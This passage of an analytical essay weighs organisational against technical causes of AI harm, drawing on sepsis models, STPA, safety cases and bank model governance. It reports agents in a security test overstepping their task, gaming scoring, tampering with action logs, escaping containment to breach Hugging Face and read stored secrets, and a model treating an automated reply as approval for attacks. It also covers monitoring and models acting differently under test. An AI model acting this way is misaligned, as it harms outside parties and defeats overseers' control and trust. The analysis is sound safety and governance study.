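Consultants who argue that AI problems are organisational often cite research on failed projects. *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 65 experienced data scientists and engineers. It gives five reasons for failure: people misunderstand or miscommunicate the problem they want AI to solve, lack the data to train a useful model, chase the newest technology instead of solving a real problem, underinvest in infrastructure, or choose a problem that is too hard for AI.

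Several of these causes are organisational, but none is a lack of anyone with the right to decide. The closest is the misunderstood problem. ITPro describes how leaders may lack the technical knowledge, and data scientists the business context, so that the team builds a model that doesn't quite fit the problem. This can happen even when everyone's authority is clear. The shortage of data and the difficulty of the task are closer to limits on what a model can do.

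RAND interviewed the people who build models, who may find it easier to see their managers' mistakes than their own. Executives might have given a different account. The interviews also did not measure how often AI projects fail. RAND takes its figure of more than 80% from other sources and qualifies it with "by some estimates".

IDM's *Governance Issues Top Barrier to AI Success* cites a survey by the research firm TDWI to report that governance, rather than technology, is the main reason AI projects struggle. In the survey, 49% of respondents named governance as a frustration and 46% named hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. With 155 qualifying responses, that is a difference of about five people, which is weak evidence for ranking governance above technology.

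A project can also fail without harming anyone. If the insurer spends £2 million on a claims model that nobody uses, no customer loses anything. But a model that refuses burst-pipe claims cheaply and quickly may look like a success for months while it harms customers. Cigna's batch denials worked as the company had designed them. Research on wasted money can therefore explain why companies don't get what they paid for, but it explains little about why customers get hurt.

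### Systems that do not work

There is also a case against looking at the organisation first. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that debates about AI ethics and policy tend to assume that deployed systems work, when many do not. One of their examples is a Michigan system that falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment-benefit fraud.

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" describes several ways a system can fail to work. Some tasks are impossible, such as identifying criminals from their faces. Some systems have design faults or lack safety features. Others work in testing but fail in use, and some never did what their sellers claimed. In each case, discussing who should oversee the system can distract from whether it does anything useful.

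A faulty model is a serious problem for organisational explanations. If the model's refusals of claims are no better than chance, giving a reviewer the power to override them mostly gives her more work. Clear records of who approved the model would help customers identify who was responsible, but wouldn't get their claims paid. An organisation with a broken system should stop using it, and a debate about decision rights can delay that.

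However, somebody still has to switch the system off or refuse to buy it. A broken model harms customers only after an organisation has approved it, often on the seller's evidence. So the argument supports fixing or rejecting the model, but it also makes the right to approve more important than the right to override.

The paper also predates the current generation of general-purpose models, which are far more capable than those of 2022, so its examples can't show how often a system bought today fails to work. Some of its categories of failure don't depend on capability, though. Better models still won't be able to detect criminality from a person's photograph, and a more fluent product may be easier to oversell.

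### One model at several sites

Hospitals are a promising place to look for evidence that the same model does more harm under worse authority structures, because many of them use the same software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The best-known study is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). It tested a model made by Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, on about 38,000 hospital stays in a single hospital system, at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. This supports Raji and colleagues, because even a hospital with excellent lines of authority would have received poor warnings.

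Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) compared the same sepsis model across nine hospitals in one network. It performed worse where sepsis was more common and patients had more other illnesses. This makes the effect of authority hard to isolate, because installing the same software everywhere does not keep model quality constant. If one hospital has more missed cases than another, the reason may be its patients rather than how it assigns authority.

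Two other studies looked at how staff responded to warnings. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) followed a different sepsis system in five hospitals. After adjusting for differences between patients, the risk of death was about 19% lower in relative terms for patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than for those whose alert waited longer. But the researchers did not randomise which alerts got a quick answer. A ward that answers quickly may also have more nurses, and a clinician may respond faster to a patient whose sepsis is easier to recognise and treat.

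Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial of Epic's model with about 600 patients in one emergency department. Doctors and pharmacists saw the model's alerts for only some of the patients, who got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The same model had looked poor in Michigan, so a weak model can still help when the right people see its warnings. However, the trial varied only who received information, not who had authority.

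Outside hospitals, the nearest equivalent is the hiring study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which managers all had the same test, but it did not assign discretion at random either. None of this research varies who has the right to stop a system, or who must answer for it, while holding everything else constant.

An insurer with many regional offices that use the same version of its claims model could run a trial to measure the effect of reviewers' authority. It could choose half the offices at random and give a named reviewer in each the right to pause refusals for 24 hours. In the other offices, reviewers could only recommend a pause. Every office would have the same staffing, complaint figures and deadlines, since otherwise the trial might measure the effect of extra time or information instead. The insurer would count wrongful payments and delays as well as wrongful refusals, because an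 office that paused constantly could prevent wrongful refusals but keep claimants waiting.

The trial should randomise whole offices rather than individual reviewers, because a pause affects all of an office's claims. It should also freeze the model throughout, because an update halfway through would change the errors that reviewers have to catch, possibly more in some offices than in others.

If clear authority cut harm from 4 claims in 1,000 to 2, the insurer's trial would need about 12,000 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. In practice it would need more, because claims at the same office share staff and weather.

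Planting errors would allow a much smaller trial. The insurer could add wrongful refusals to the queue and, before any letters went out, cancel those that got through. In the formula above, 20% of errors get past both the reviewer and everyone else. If clear authority halved that to 10%, about 200 planted errors in each group would be enough to detect the difference, before allowing for differences between offices. Planting also fixes the number of errors in advance, so a difference between the groups couldn't come from the model.

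Without a trial, a researcher could compare offices that have already adopted the pause button with those that will adopt it later. This comparison could mislead, because offices tend to change their rules after something has gone wrong. If an office gives its reviewer a pause button after a terrible December, it will probably have fewer wrongful refusals in April even if the button does nothing, because pipes will have stopped freezing by then.

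Even the trial with planted errors would measure only how authority affects the handling of mistakes after the model has made them. It couldn't show whether an insurer with clear authority over approval would have bought a better model, or none at all. To study that, researchers would have to follow many proposed systems through to use or rejection, and no incident database contains the rejected ones.

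## How technical safety researchers respond

The insurer's trial would take for granted that when a reviewer pauses refusals, the refusals stop. That is a safe assumption about a model that only returns scores, but an AI agent may find a way round a restriction. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and stay within the limits they set, object that accounts of decision rights neglect this possibility. Their argument has four steps:

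1. An organisation can assign authority only over a system that keeps to it.
2. Some models do not keep to it.
3. More capable models can do more before anyone acts.
4. Clear authority is therefore not enough to prevent harm.

People who favour organisational explanations can answer each step. First, authority doesn't always depend on obedience. A bank tells clerks to stay out of the vault but also locks it. Similarly, an AI agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, even if its training has made it inclined to. Alignment researchers reply that such restrictions work only as long as the agent can't get around them, and some study how well they hold up. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues test safeguards on the assumption that a model is trying to defeat them. One safeguard uses a weaker but more trusted model to check the stronger model's work.

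Even when a model breaks its limits, someone has chosen to run it and can stop it once they learn of the problem. But a model may behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested, so the person approving it could read a clean report about a model that breaks its limits in use.

The answer to the point about speed is to act sooner, with better monitoring and on-call staff who can stop a system without asking anyone. How much sooner depends on the model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which models tried to take control of a well-defended simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, taking a median of 42.6 hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in a median of 15.4 hours. An organisation that needs 24 hours to notice and stop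 an intruder would stop GPT-6 Astra's median run in time, but not GPT-6.2 Astra's.

The test had no human defenders, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that much of the centre's advice was organisational: knowing which systems are connected and who owns them, responding quickly, and practising the response. The centre acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

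The conclusion that clear authority is not enough is the easiest step to accept, since hardly anyone claims otherwise. Clear authority can still help without being sufficient, and the disagreement is over how much it helps when a model is working against it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was running the test, called ExploitGym, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it never intended to release. Each agent had to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of characters. The agents worked in isolated environments without direct internet access, though they could install software from a shared internal server. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

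OpenAI published a technical report on the breach in August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they learned in six days at the company. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

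The two reports made these findings about the models' behaviour:

- About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.
- The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. At least one declined to take part for that reason.
- They mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fake a pass. Many had concluded that their tasks were impossible. In OpenAI's own tests no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that group accounts for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.
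- At least 20% of the agents studied showed interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% did tamper with it, in small experiments.
- According to OpenAI, training had rewarded similar conduct. Over one of the training runs behind the research model, attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common.

OpenAI's report also contains findings about containment, monitoring and responsibility:

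- Agents in separate runs shared one software server and the same login for it, so they had somewhere to leave notes for one another.
- Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June an alarm led staff to the message board. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the test.
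- On 5 July, after the server had crashed, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server and closed the routes they knew about, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the message board was. Testing resumed on 7 July.
- OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on coding agents that its staff used, rather than on research runs. It believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

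Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July OpenAI found the connection between the attack and its own agents.

Alignment researchers can point out that the instructions clearly restricted agents to the specified flaw. The agents understood this and still spent days looking for ways around it. After the repair, they reached the internet by another route within about a day of the restart. If OpenAI had merely made someone responsible for the server, the agents would have had no reason to behave differently.

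Those who favour the organisational explanation can point out that on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, staff had the relevant facts and let the test continue. Stopping it for an afternoon would have achieved little, since even the later repair failed. But the breach of Hugging Face would probably not have happened if staff had kept the test stopped until agents could no longer reach one another or the internet. It also would not have happened if the model had stayed within its task, so both the organisational and technical explanations pass the but-for test.

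Commentators could therefore read the same report differently. The advisory firm IANS titled its piece *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considered the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security.

It is less certain that *unclear* authority was to blame. OpenAI has promised to "clarify decision rights for misalignment incidents", covering who can pause an activity, isolate a system, notify other companies and approve a restart. That suggests these rights had been vague. However, nothing in its account suggests that anyone wanted to stop the test on 27 June but lacked the power. The responders may instead have misjudged what they saw.

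OpenAI's new rule would help in either case. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are now expected to pause the activity. On 27 June the responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so under this rule they would have had to pause it. The rule leaves them less room to misjudge a warning, and an employee who pauses an expensive test is following instructions rather than taking a personal risk.

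The evidence is better on what the agents did during the attack, which outsiders have examined, than on training, monitoring and responsibility, where the findings come from OpenAI alone. Wijk and colleagues could examine the agents' messages and reasoning, but the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, as well as OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned remedies. Their review was also limited because OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and because the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts.

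A reader of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to these terms and asked for access like the NTSB's. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's own proposal for outsiders to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies address the cause. An NTSB-style investigator would also interview the responders who let the test continue and find out what they had been told in May.

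### The same test with different models

To show that the model matters, a researcher has to keep the setting constant and change the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI did this before GPT-6 Astra's release. AISI gave three OpenAI models the same simulated security work and counted the runs in which a model completed an attack on software outside its assignment. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

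The attacks took place in a simulation, with the filters that normally block such activity switched off. AISI's main reservation was that the model may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently as a result. The figures count completed attacks, so they reflect both a model's willingness to attack and its skill. GPT-5.5's zero could mean that it was less willing to attack or that it lacked the skill to succeed.

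GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In an organisation, this would be a request for approval that reached nobody. A person answering "no" might have prevented many of the attacks, but the test did not include this.

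When AISI changed the instructions to limit the work explicitly to a list of local components, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out full attacks on simulated internet targets. This is probably the best evidence for the alignment reply, because the model sometimes crossed an explicit limit.

But the ranking of models can change with the setting. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites another simulation, in which GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour over 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

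AISI's accident in July, when its test agents acted against real people and organisations, also seems to implicate particular models. AISI ran the challenge 122 times and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. These counts suggest a difference between models, but the comparison is fair only if each model had a similar number of runs.

After the breach, OpenAI tried the reverse and changed the setting around a model. In preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. This drop can't be compared directly with AISI's result, in which one model attacked nearly five times as often as another, because the two tests measured different behaviour and OpenAI was testing its own remedy. Still, somebody decided to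 run ExploitGym without those instructions, and that decision made a large difference to what the models did.

### Treating the organisation as part of the system

Safety engineers take a third position, that it was a mistake to separate the model from the organisation. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents happen when a system's controls fail to keep it within safe limits, and she counts managers and regulators among the controllers, along with software. Accidents can happen even when every part works as its designers specified. For example, NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 because the software mistook the jolt of the landing legs unfolding for a touchdown and shut off the engines high above the ground.

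Her method for finding such problems in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which has four steps. Suppose, for example, that a hospital installs software that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis.

In step 1, the analysts define the losses the hospital wants to avoid, which are a patient dying of untreated sepsis and a patient being harmed by treatment she didn't need. They then name the hazards, which are conditions of the system that could lead to a loss. One hazard is that a patient with signs of sepsis goes an hour without an examination. The corresponding requirement is that a clinician examine every such patient within the hour.

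**Step 2: draw the control structure.** The analysts map who controls what, and what information each controller gets back.

| Controller | What it controls | What it learns in return |
|---|---|---|
| Software supplier | The model, and the default score that triggers an alert | Complaints from the hospital |
| IT department | Whether alerts are on | Error messages |
| Alert software | Which patients it flags | Test results, pulse, temperature |
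| Ward nurse | Whether she examines a flagged patient | The alert, marked "seen" once anyone opens it |
| Emergency team's nurse | Whether he examines a flagged patient | The same alert, with the same mark |
| Doctor | Treatment | The nurses' reports and test results |

**Step 3 of STPA is to find the unsafe control actions.** A control action is a decision or command that affects the process. Analysts consider four ways each one could be unsafe.

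| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | No nurse examines a flagged patient |
| Somebody takes it when it does harm | A doctor gives large amounts of fluid to a patient who has heart failure and no sepsis |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A doctor orders antibiotics five hours after the alert |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | IT silences alerts for a ten-minute update and leaves them off all night |

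**The fourth step is to work out how each could happen.** In the case of the patient whom no nurse examines, the alert goes to both nurses. The ward nurse opens it, knows that the emergency team has it too, and continues her medicine round. The emergency nurse sees the alert marked "seen" on his screen and assumes that she is with the patient. Both have followed the procedure, and the software has worked as designed. The patient goes unexamined because two controllers share one duty and each has good reason to think that the other has done it.

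The analysts also find that nobody at the hospital is responsible for deciding whether to adjust the score that triggers an alert. The supplier sets a default and expects each hospital to tune it to its own patients. The committee that chose the software disbanded after the launch. The IT department can change the score, but only when a doctor tells it to, and no doctor has that job. Nobody in the diagram receives a count of the sepsis cases that the software missed. If the default suits the hospital badly, it could stay wrong for years.

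Researchers then turn these scenarios into requirements. An alert might stay open until a named nurse records an examination, and pass to the emergency team if nobody records one within fifteen minutes. A named doctor might receive the missed cases each month and have the right to change the score.

Duplicated control contributed to a 2002 midair collision over Überlingen in southern Germany that killed 71 people. An air traffic controller instructed one crew to descend while their plane's automatic warning system signaled them to climb. They obeyed the controller. The other crew also descended, following their own plane's warning system. The rules at the time did not make clear which instruction had priority.

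STPA can also describe the Hugging Face breach. Stopping the test was a control action that nobody took on 27 June, and resuming it was one that somebody took too early on 7 July. The leaders' picture of the system omitted the message board. The agents were also controllers with a wrong picture of the system. They assumed that a scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had found the answer, and the attack began as an attempt to fool that scorer, but OpenAI had no such check. By Wijk and colleagues' account, the agents had already worked out how to generate the hidden strings and could have earned full marks just by submitting them.

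An alignment researcher might object that the analysts would have had to think of the message board beforehand, because STPA examines the connections that people have drawn and the agents created new ones. STPA-Sec, a version of the method for security problems, would help because analysts using it assume that an adversary is looking for a way through. But it still depends on how well they can anticipate an agent that may be better than they are at finding flaws.

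### Whether STPA finds what other methods miss

Leveson and John Thomas report in the *STPA Handbook* (2018) that in comparisons on real systems, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, often involving software or cases where nothing had broken. Leveson invented STPA, so independent comparisons would be more convincing, and their results are less one-sided. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) analysed a collision-avoidance system for cars with both STPA and failure mode and effects analysis, which considers how each part of a system could fail. The two methods gave similar results.

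Researchers have begun to use STPA on AI. Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2022) applied it to the databases that US states use to monitor prescriptions for addictive drugs, some of which give patients a risk score. Rismani and colleagues (2023) analysed the development of an image generator with both STPA and failure mode analysis, and found hazards in the interactions between development teams as well as in the model. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a published argument that an AI agent inside a company is safe. He concluded that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss.

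These demonstrations come from people who already thought STPA was promising. They produce lists of possible hazards, and a longer list is better only if the added hazards matter. STPA doesn't estimate probabilities, so the hospital can't use it to decide whether to fix the "seen" mark or the alert score first. Nobody has shown that AI developers who use it have fewer accidents.

### When a safeguard adds to the danger

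People usually respond to an STPA analysis, or to an accident, by adding safeguards. The sociologist Charles Perrow warned in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that this can make a complex system harder to understand. Every safeguard is another part that can fail or interact with the rest in unexpected ways. One of his cases is the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where designers added metal plates inside the vessel as a late safety measure. In 1966 a piece of the plating came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

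Something similar happened at OpenAI. The software server was a safeguard that let agents install packages without contacting the public internet, but it became their main way out. On 19 July, agents that had broken further into OpenAI's own systems read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the company's security monitoring tool.

OpenAI's plan relies on several overlapping, independent controls, so that an agent would have to defeat all of them. Perrow would object that people tend to discover after an accident how independent their controls were. But some of OpenAI's changes remove parts instead of adding them. For example, it removed the software server from the research environment, so agents can't exploit it there.

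Perrow also saw a dilemma about authority. The people closest to a system need freedom to improvise when it can fail in unexpected ways, but they need a fixed plan that everyone follows at once when trouble spreads fast. He thought an organisation could not fully do both, and that some technologies, including nuclear power, were therefore not worth the risk. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a fixed plan for stopping, but deciding whether it is safe to restart still requires people who understand what went wrong.

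His theory is hard to test, because an analyst can nearly always describe a system as complex after it has failed. His argument also doesn't imply that fewer safeguards are safer. The hospital could give one nurse the job instead of splitting responsibility between two, which would be simpler and probably safer. Removing the monitoring from OpenAI's test environment would also have made it simpler, but not necessarily safer.

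### Organisational risk within AI safety

Alignment and organisational researchers are less divided than the argument so far suggests. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), one of the founding papers of the technical field, lists five problems. They include reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, and distributional shift, in which a system meets conditions unlike those of its training. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2023), Raji and Dobbe re-examine this list using real incidents. They find that it covers a range of failures, but that explaining how systems and their safeguards fail in practice also requires examining the people and institutions around them.

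Distributional shift describes both the claims model, which had no frozen pipes in its training data, and the committee that approved it for winter use. The Hugging Face attack began with both reward hacking and impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be attacked in the required way. Someone had to decide whether to keep those tasks and whether to let agents work on them for days.

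*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) treats organisational risk as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, competitive races and rogue AI systems. It argues that a laboratory with good intentions and no rivals could still have a disastrous accident. One of its examples is from OpenAI in 2019, when a programming error reversed the reward used to train a language model, and the model learned to produce sexually explicit text while the researchers slept. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), who ran the experiment, suggested a mechanism like the cord in Toyota's factories, which would have let any of the people rating the text stop the training.

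Hendrycks and his co-authors want laboratories to have internal auditors, a chief risk officer and plans for responding to incidents. They also warn that a company can label work as safety research when it mainly makes a model more capable. An organisation that counts such work as safety could have a large safety budget but little protection.

Most alignment researchers and most scholars of organisations would agree on the need for narrow permissions, tests before use, monitoring during use, a working way to stop the system and an honest investigation afterwards. They disagree about how long these measures will be enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a gap between what AI systems can do and what institutions can control, but stresses that a widening gap doesn't by itself prove that control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may have margin to spare. Alignment researchers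 tend to expect that margin to run out. If it does, an organisation would depend on the model's own disposition to stay within its limits, which the organisation can't create by defining the model's role.

### Safety cases

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for safety cases can be understood as an attempt to join the two sides. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use and setting. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the kinds of argument an AI developer could make. The developer might argue that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, or that the model can be trusted even though it could cause one.

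Suppose OpenAI had required a safety case before it restarted ExploitGym on 7 July.

| Claim | Evidence it would need | What staff had learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| The agents will keep to their task | Tests of the models' behaviour | Agents had taken administrator control of a server |
| If they don't, they can't get out | Attempts to break out after the repair | Staff had closed the routes they knew about |
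| If they get out, someone will notice and stop them in time | A shutdown drill | In June staff had investigated an alarm and let the test continue |

Alignment researchers would supply most of the evidence for the first claim and security engineers most of the evidence for the second, while the third is about authority and escalation. Stating the three claims together shows how much each depends on the others. Because the first claim had so little support, the restart depended on the repair, and nobody should have been comfortable with that.

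The weakness of a safety case is that its writer usually wants the system approved. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe anyway. Leveson has criticised safety cases on similar grounds, arguing that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. She would rather they looked for ways it could be unsafe.

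A developer can combine a safety case with STPA, as Mylius did when he used STPA to look for gaps in another team's safety argument. The person looking for gaps should not be the one who wants the restart, and whoever reads the findings needs the power to refuse the restart. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, so a safety case that revealed serious problems would still leave the decision with the company's leaders, though it would be harder for them to claim later that they hadn't been warned.

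## How risk managers respond

OpenAI's leaders can overrule the group that advises them on safety. Risk managers accept that somebody must make the final decision, but they want an organisation to settle beforehand who may refuse a system, who may stop it, and what happens when those people are overruled. Banks have had the most practice at this because they have used statistical models for decades to decide who gets a loan.

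### One credit model from start to finish

The consumer-lending department of a hypothetical American bank with $50 billion in assets wants a model that estimates the chance that a personal-loan applicant will fall behind on payments within a year. The model will handle about 4,000 applications a week and reject any applicant whose estimated chance is above 8%.

The department first enters the model in the bank's inventory, which lists every model in use or under development and records its purpose, data and limits. People tend to forget such lists, so the IT department won't connect a model that has no inventory number. The entry names the head of consumer lending as the owner. She decides how her department uses the model and can withdraw it, though she didn't build it.

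The bank then gives the model a risk tier, which determines how much scrutiny it gets. The model's owner proposes the lowest tier because the loans are small. The model-risk team, which works for the chief risk officer, chooses the highest because the model will decide roughly 200,000 applications a year. The team has the final say because an owner in a hurry has a reason to prefer a low tier.

Validators who had no part in building the model test it on recent applications and find that it treats missing income as zero. The bank's income data supplier has no figures for many self-employed people, so the model refuses most of them. A committee under the chief risk officer approves the model for employees only and sends self-employed applicants to human underwriters. The head of consumer lending can appeal to the chief executive, who must give the board written reasons for overruling the committee.

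In May the supplier changes its file format, and the incomes of people paid weekly go missing. The refusal rate rises from 35% to 44%, which adds 360 refusals a week. The bank finds the fault because the committee had set a limit of 40% on the refusal rate. It could not have found the fault by comparing the model's predictions with what borrowers repaid, because a refused applicant has no loan to repay.

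Crossing that limit alerts the owner and the model-risk team. If the owner hasn't acted within a day, the team can suspend automatic refusals, and only the committee can lift the suspension. Internal auditors later find that the supplier's notice of the change went to an inbox nobody read. The bank reopens the applications it wrongly refused.

In what risk managers call the three lines model, operating units run the business and manage its risks. A risk function provides expertise, monitors the operating units and challenges their decisions. Internal audit checks whether both are doing their jobs, and answers to the board rather than to management. The Institute of Internal Auditors published the current version of the model in 2020.

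| Step | Who does the work | Who can refuse or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Operating unit | IT, by not connecting an unlisted model |
| Ownership | Operating unit | The owner, who can withdraw the model at any time |
| Risk tier | Operating unit proposes | Risk function, which can insist on a higher tier |
| Validation | Risk function | The validators, by withholding their validation |
| Approval | Committee | The committee, unless the chief executive overrules it |
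| Monitoring and escalation | Operating unit and risk function | The owner at once, or the model-risk team after a day |
| Incident review | Internal audit | Nobody, though auditors can take their findings to the board |

Auditors can't stop the AI model because they would then have to audit their own decision. Under the three lines model, the risk function is supposed to challenge the operating units, but it doesn't get a veto. A bank could follow the three lines model with a risk team that only writes objections. The invented bank's rules about who can suspend the AI model and who can restart it are its own and don't come from the three lines model.

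### What American bank regulators ask for

For 15 years, US banks took most of these steps from guidance called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in 2011. In April 2026, the two agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they issued jointly with a third regulator. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models.

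The guidance that replaced SR 11-7 keeps the inventory, validation, monitoring and clear roles. It also keeps the idea of "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are competent and independent and have the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change", which is close to a definition of real authority. But it doesn't identify anyone who can refuse or stop a model, and it drops SR 11-7's sentence saying that control staff should have the authority to restrict the use of models.

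The guidance also lets a bank with an urgent business need use a model before validating it, if the bank considers suitable controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of model risk breaks a law or makes the bank unsafe.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers the invented bank's credit model but not an AI agent that reads applicants' documents and sends the refusals, although the agent could do more damage. For such systems, the guidance refers banks to their general risk management. The OCC said in April that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of both kinds of AI.

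The Federal Reserve's definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic, and rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Neither Robodebt's division by 26 nor Cigna's matching of codes was a model by that definition. A bank that used it to decide which systems need an owner would miss systems like these, which did harm without any statistical error.

### Standards and laws outside banking supervision

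The US standards agency NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Under the heading GOVERN, NIST asks organisations to document who does what about AI risk, keep an inventory of their AI systems, define roles for human oversight, and have executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. Under a separate heading, MANAGE, it asks them to assign responsibility for deactivating a system whose behaviour is inconsistent with its intended use.

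ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, requires top management to assign responsibilities and authorities and communicate them. Organisations that adopt it also need a way for staff to report concerns and a division of responsibilities with suppliers and customers. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. The certificate covers the management system as a whole, so a bank could hold one without knowing whether anyone could switch off its credit model at the weekend.

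The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on the developers and deployers of high-risk systems, which include those that score people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can disregard or reverse its output and can stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the developer and the authorities. The Act lets the deployer choose which employee will stop the system.

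Those duties have not started. An amending law postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, they would probably not apply to the insurer in the burst-pipes case, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not home-insurance claims.

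Britain's Senior Managers regime has applied to banks since 2016 and to insurers since 2018. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. When a firm breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, regulators can penalise her personally if they show that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime has no separate post for AI, and the Financial Conduct Authority's view in 2024 was that existing senior managers are responsible for AI in their own areas. If a bank uses approved internal models to calculate its capital requirements, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) also expects it to give a senior manager overall responsibility for model risk.

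### Rules for the laboratories

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, closely resembles a bank's rulebook. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with duties in the AI Act. Its chapter on the most capable models divides responsibility for severe risks into four kinds. A board committee oversees the risks, executives own them, another executive such as a chief risk officer monitors them, and internal or external auditors check the work of the other three. The monitoring executive can't also run research or product development. Uber broke a similar principle when it gave its head of operations the duties of a safety manager.

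Illinois has passed a binding law, SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 6 July and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law protects employees who raise safety concerns and gives them confidential channels for doing so. According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), large developers must publish a framework that covers internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company.

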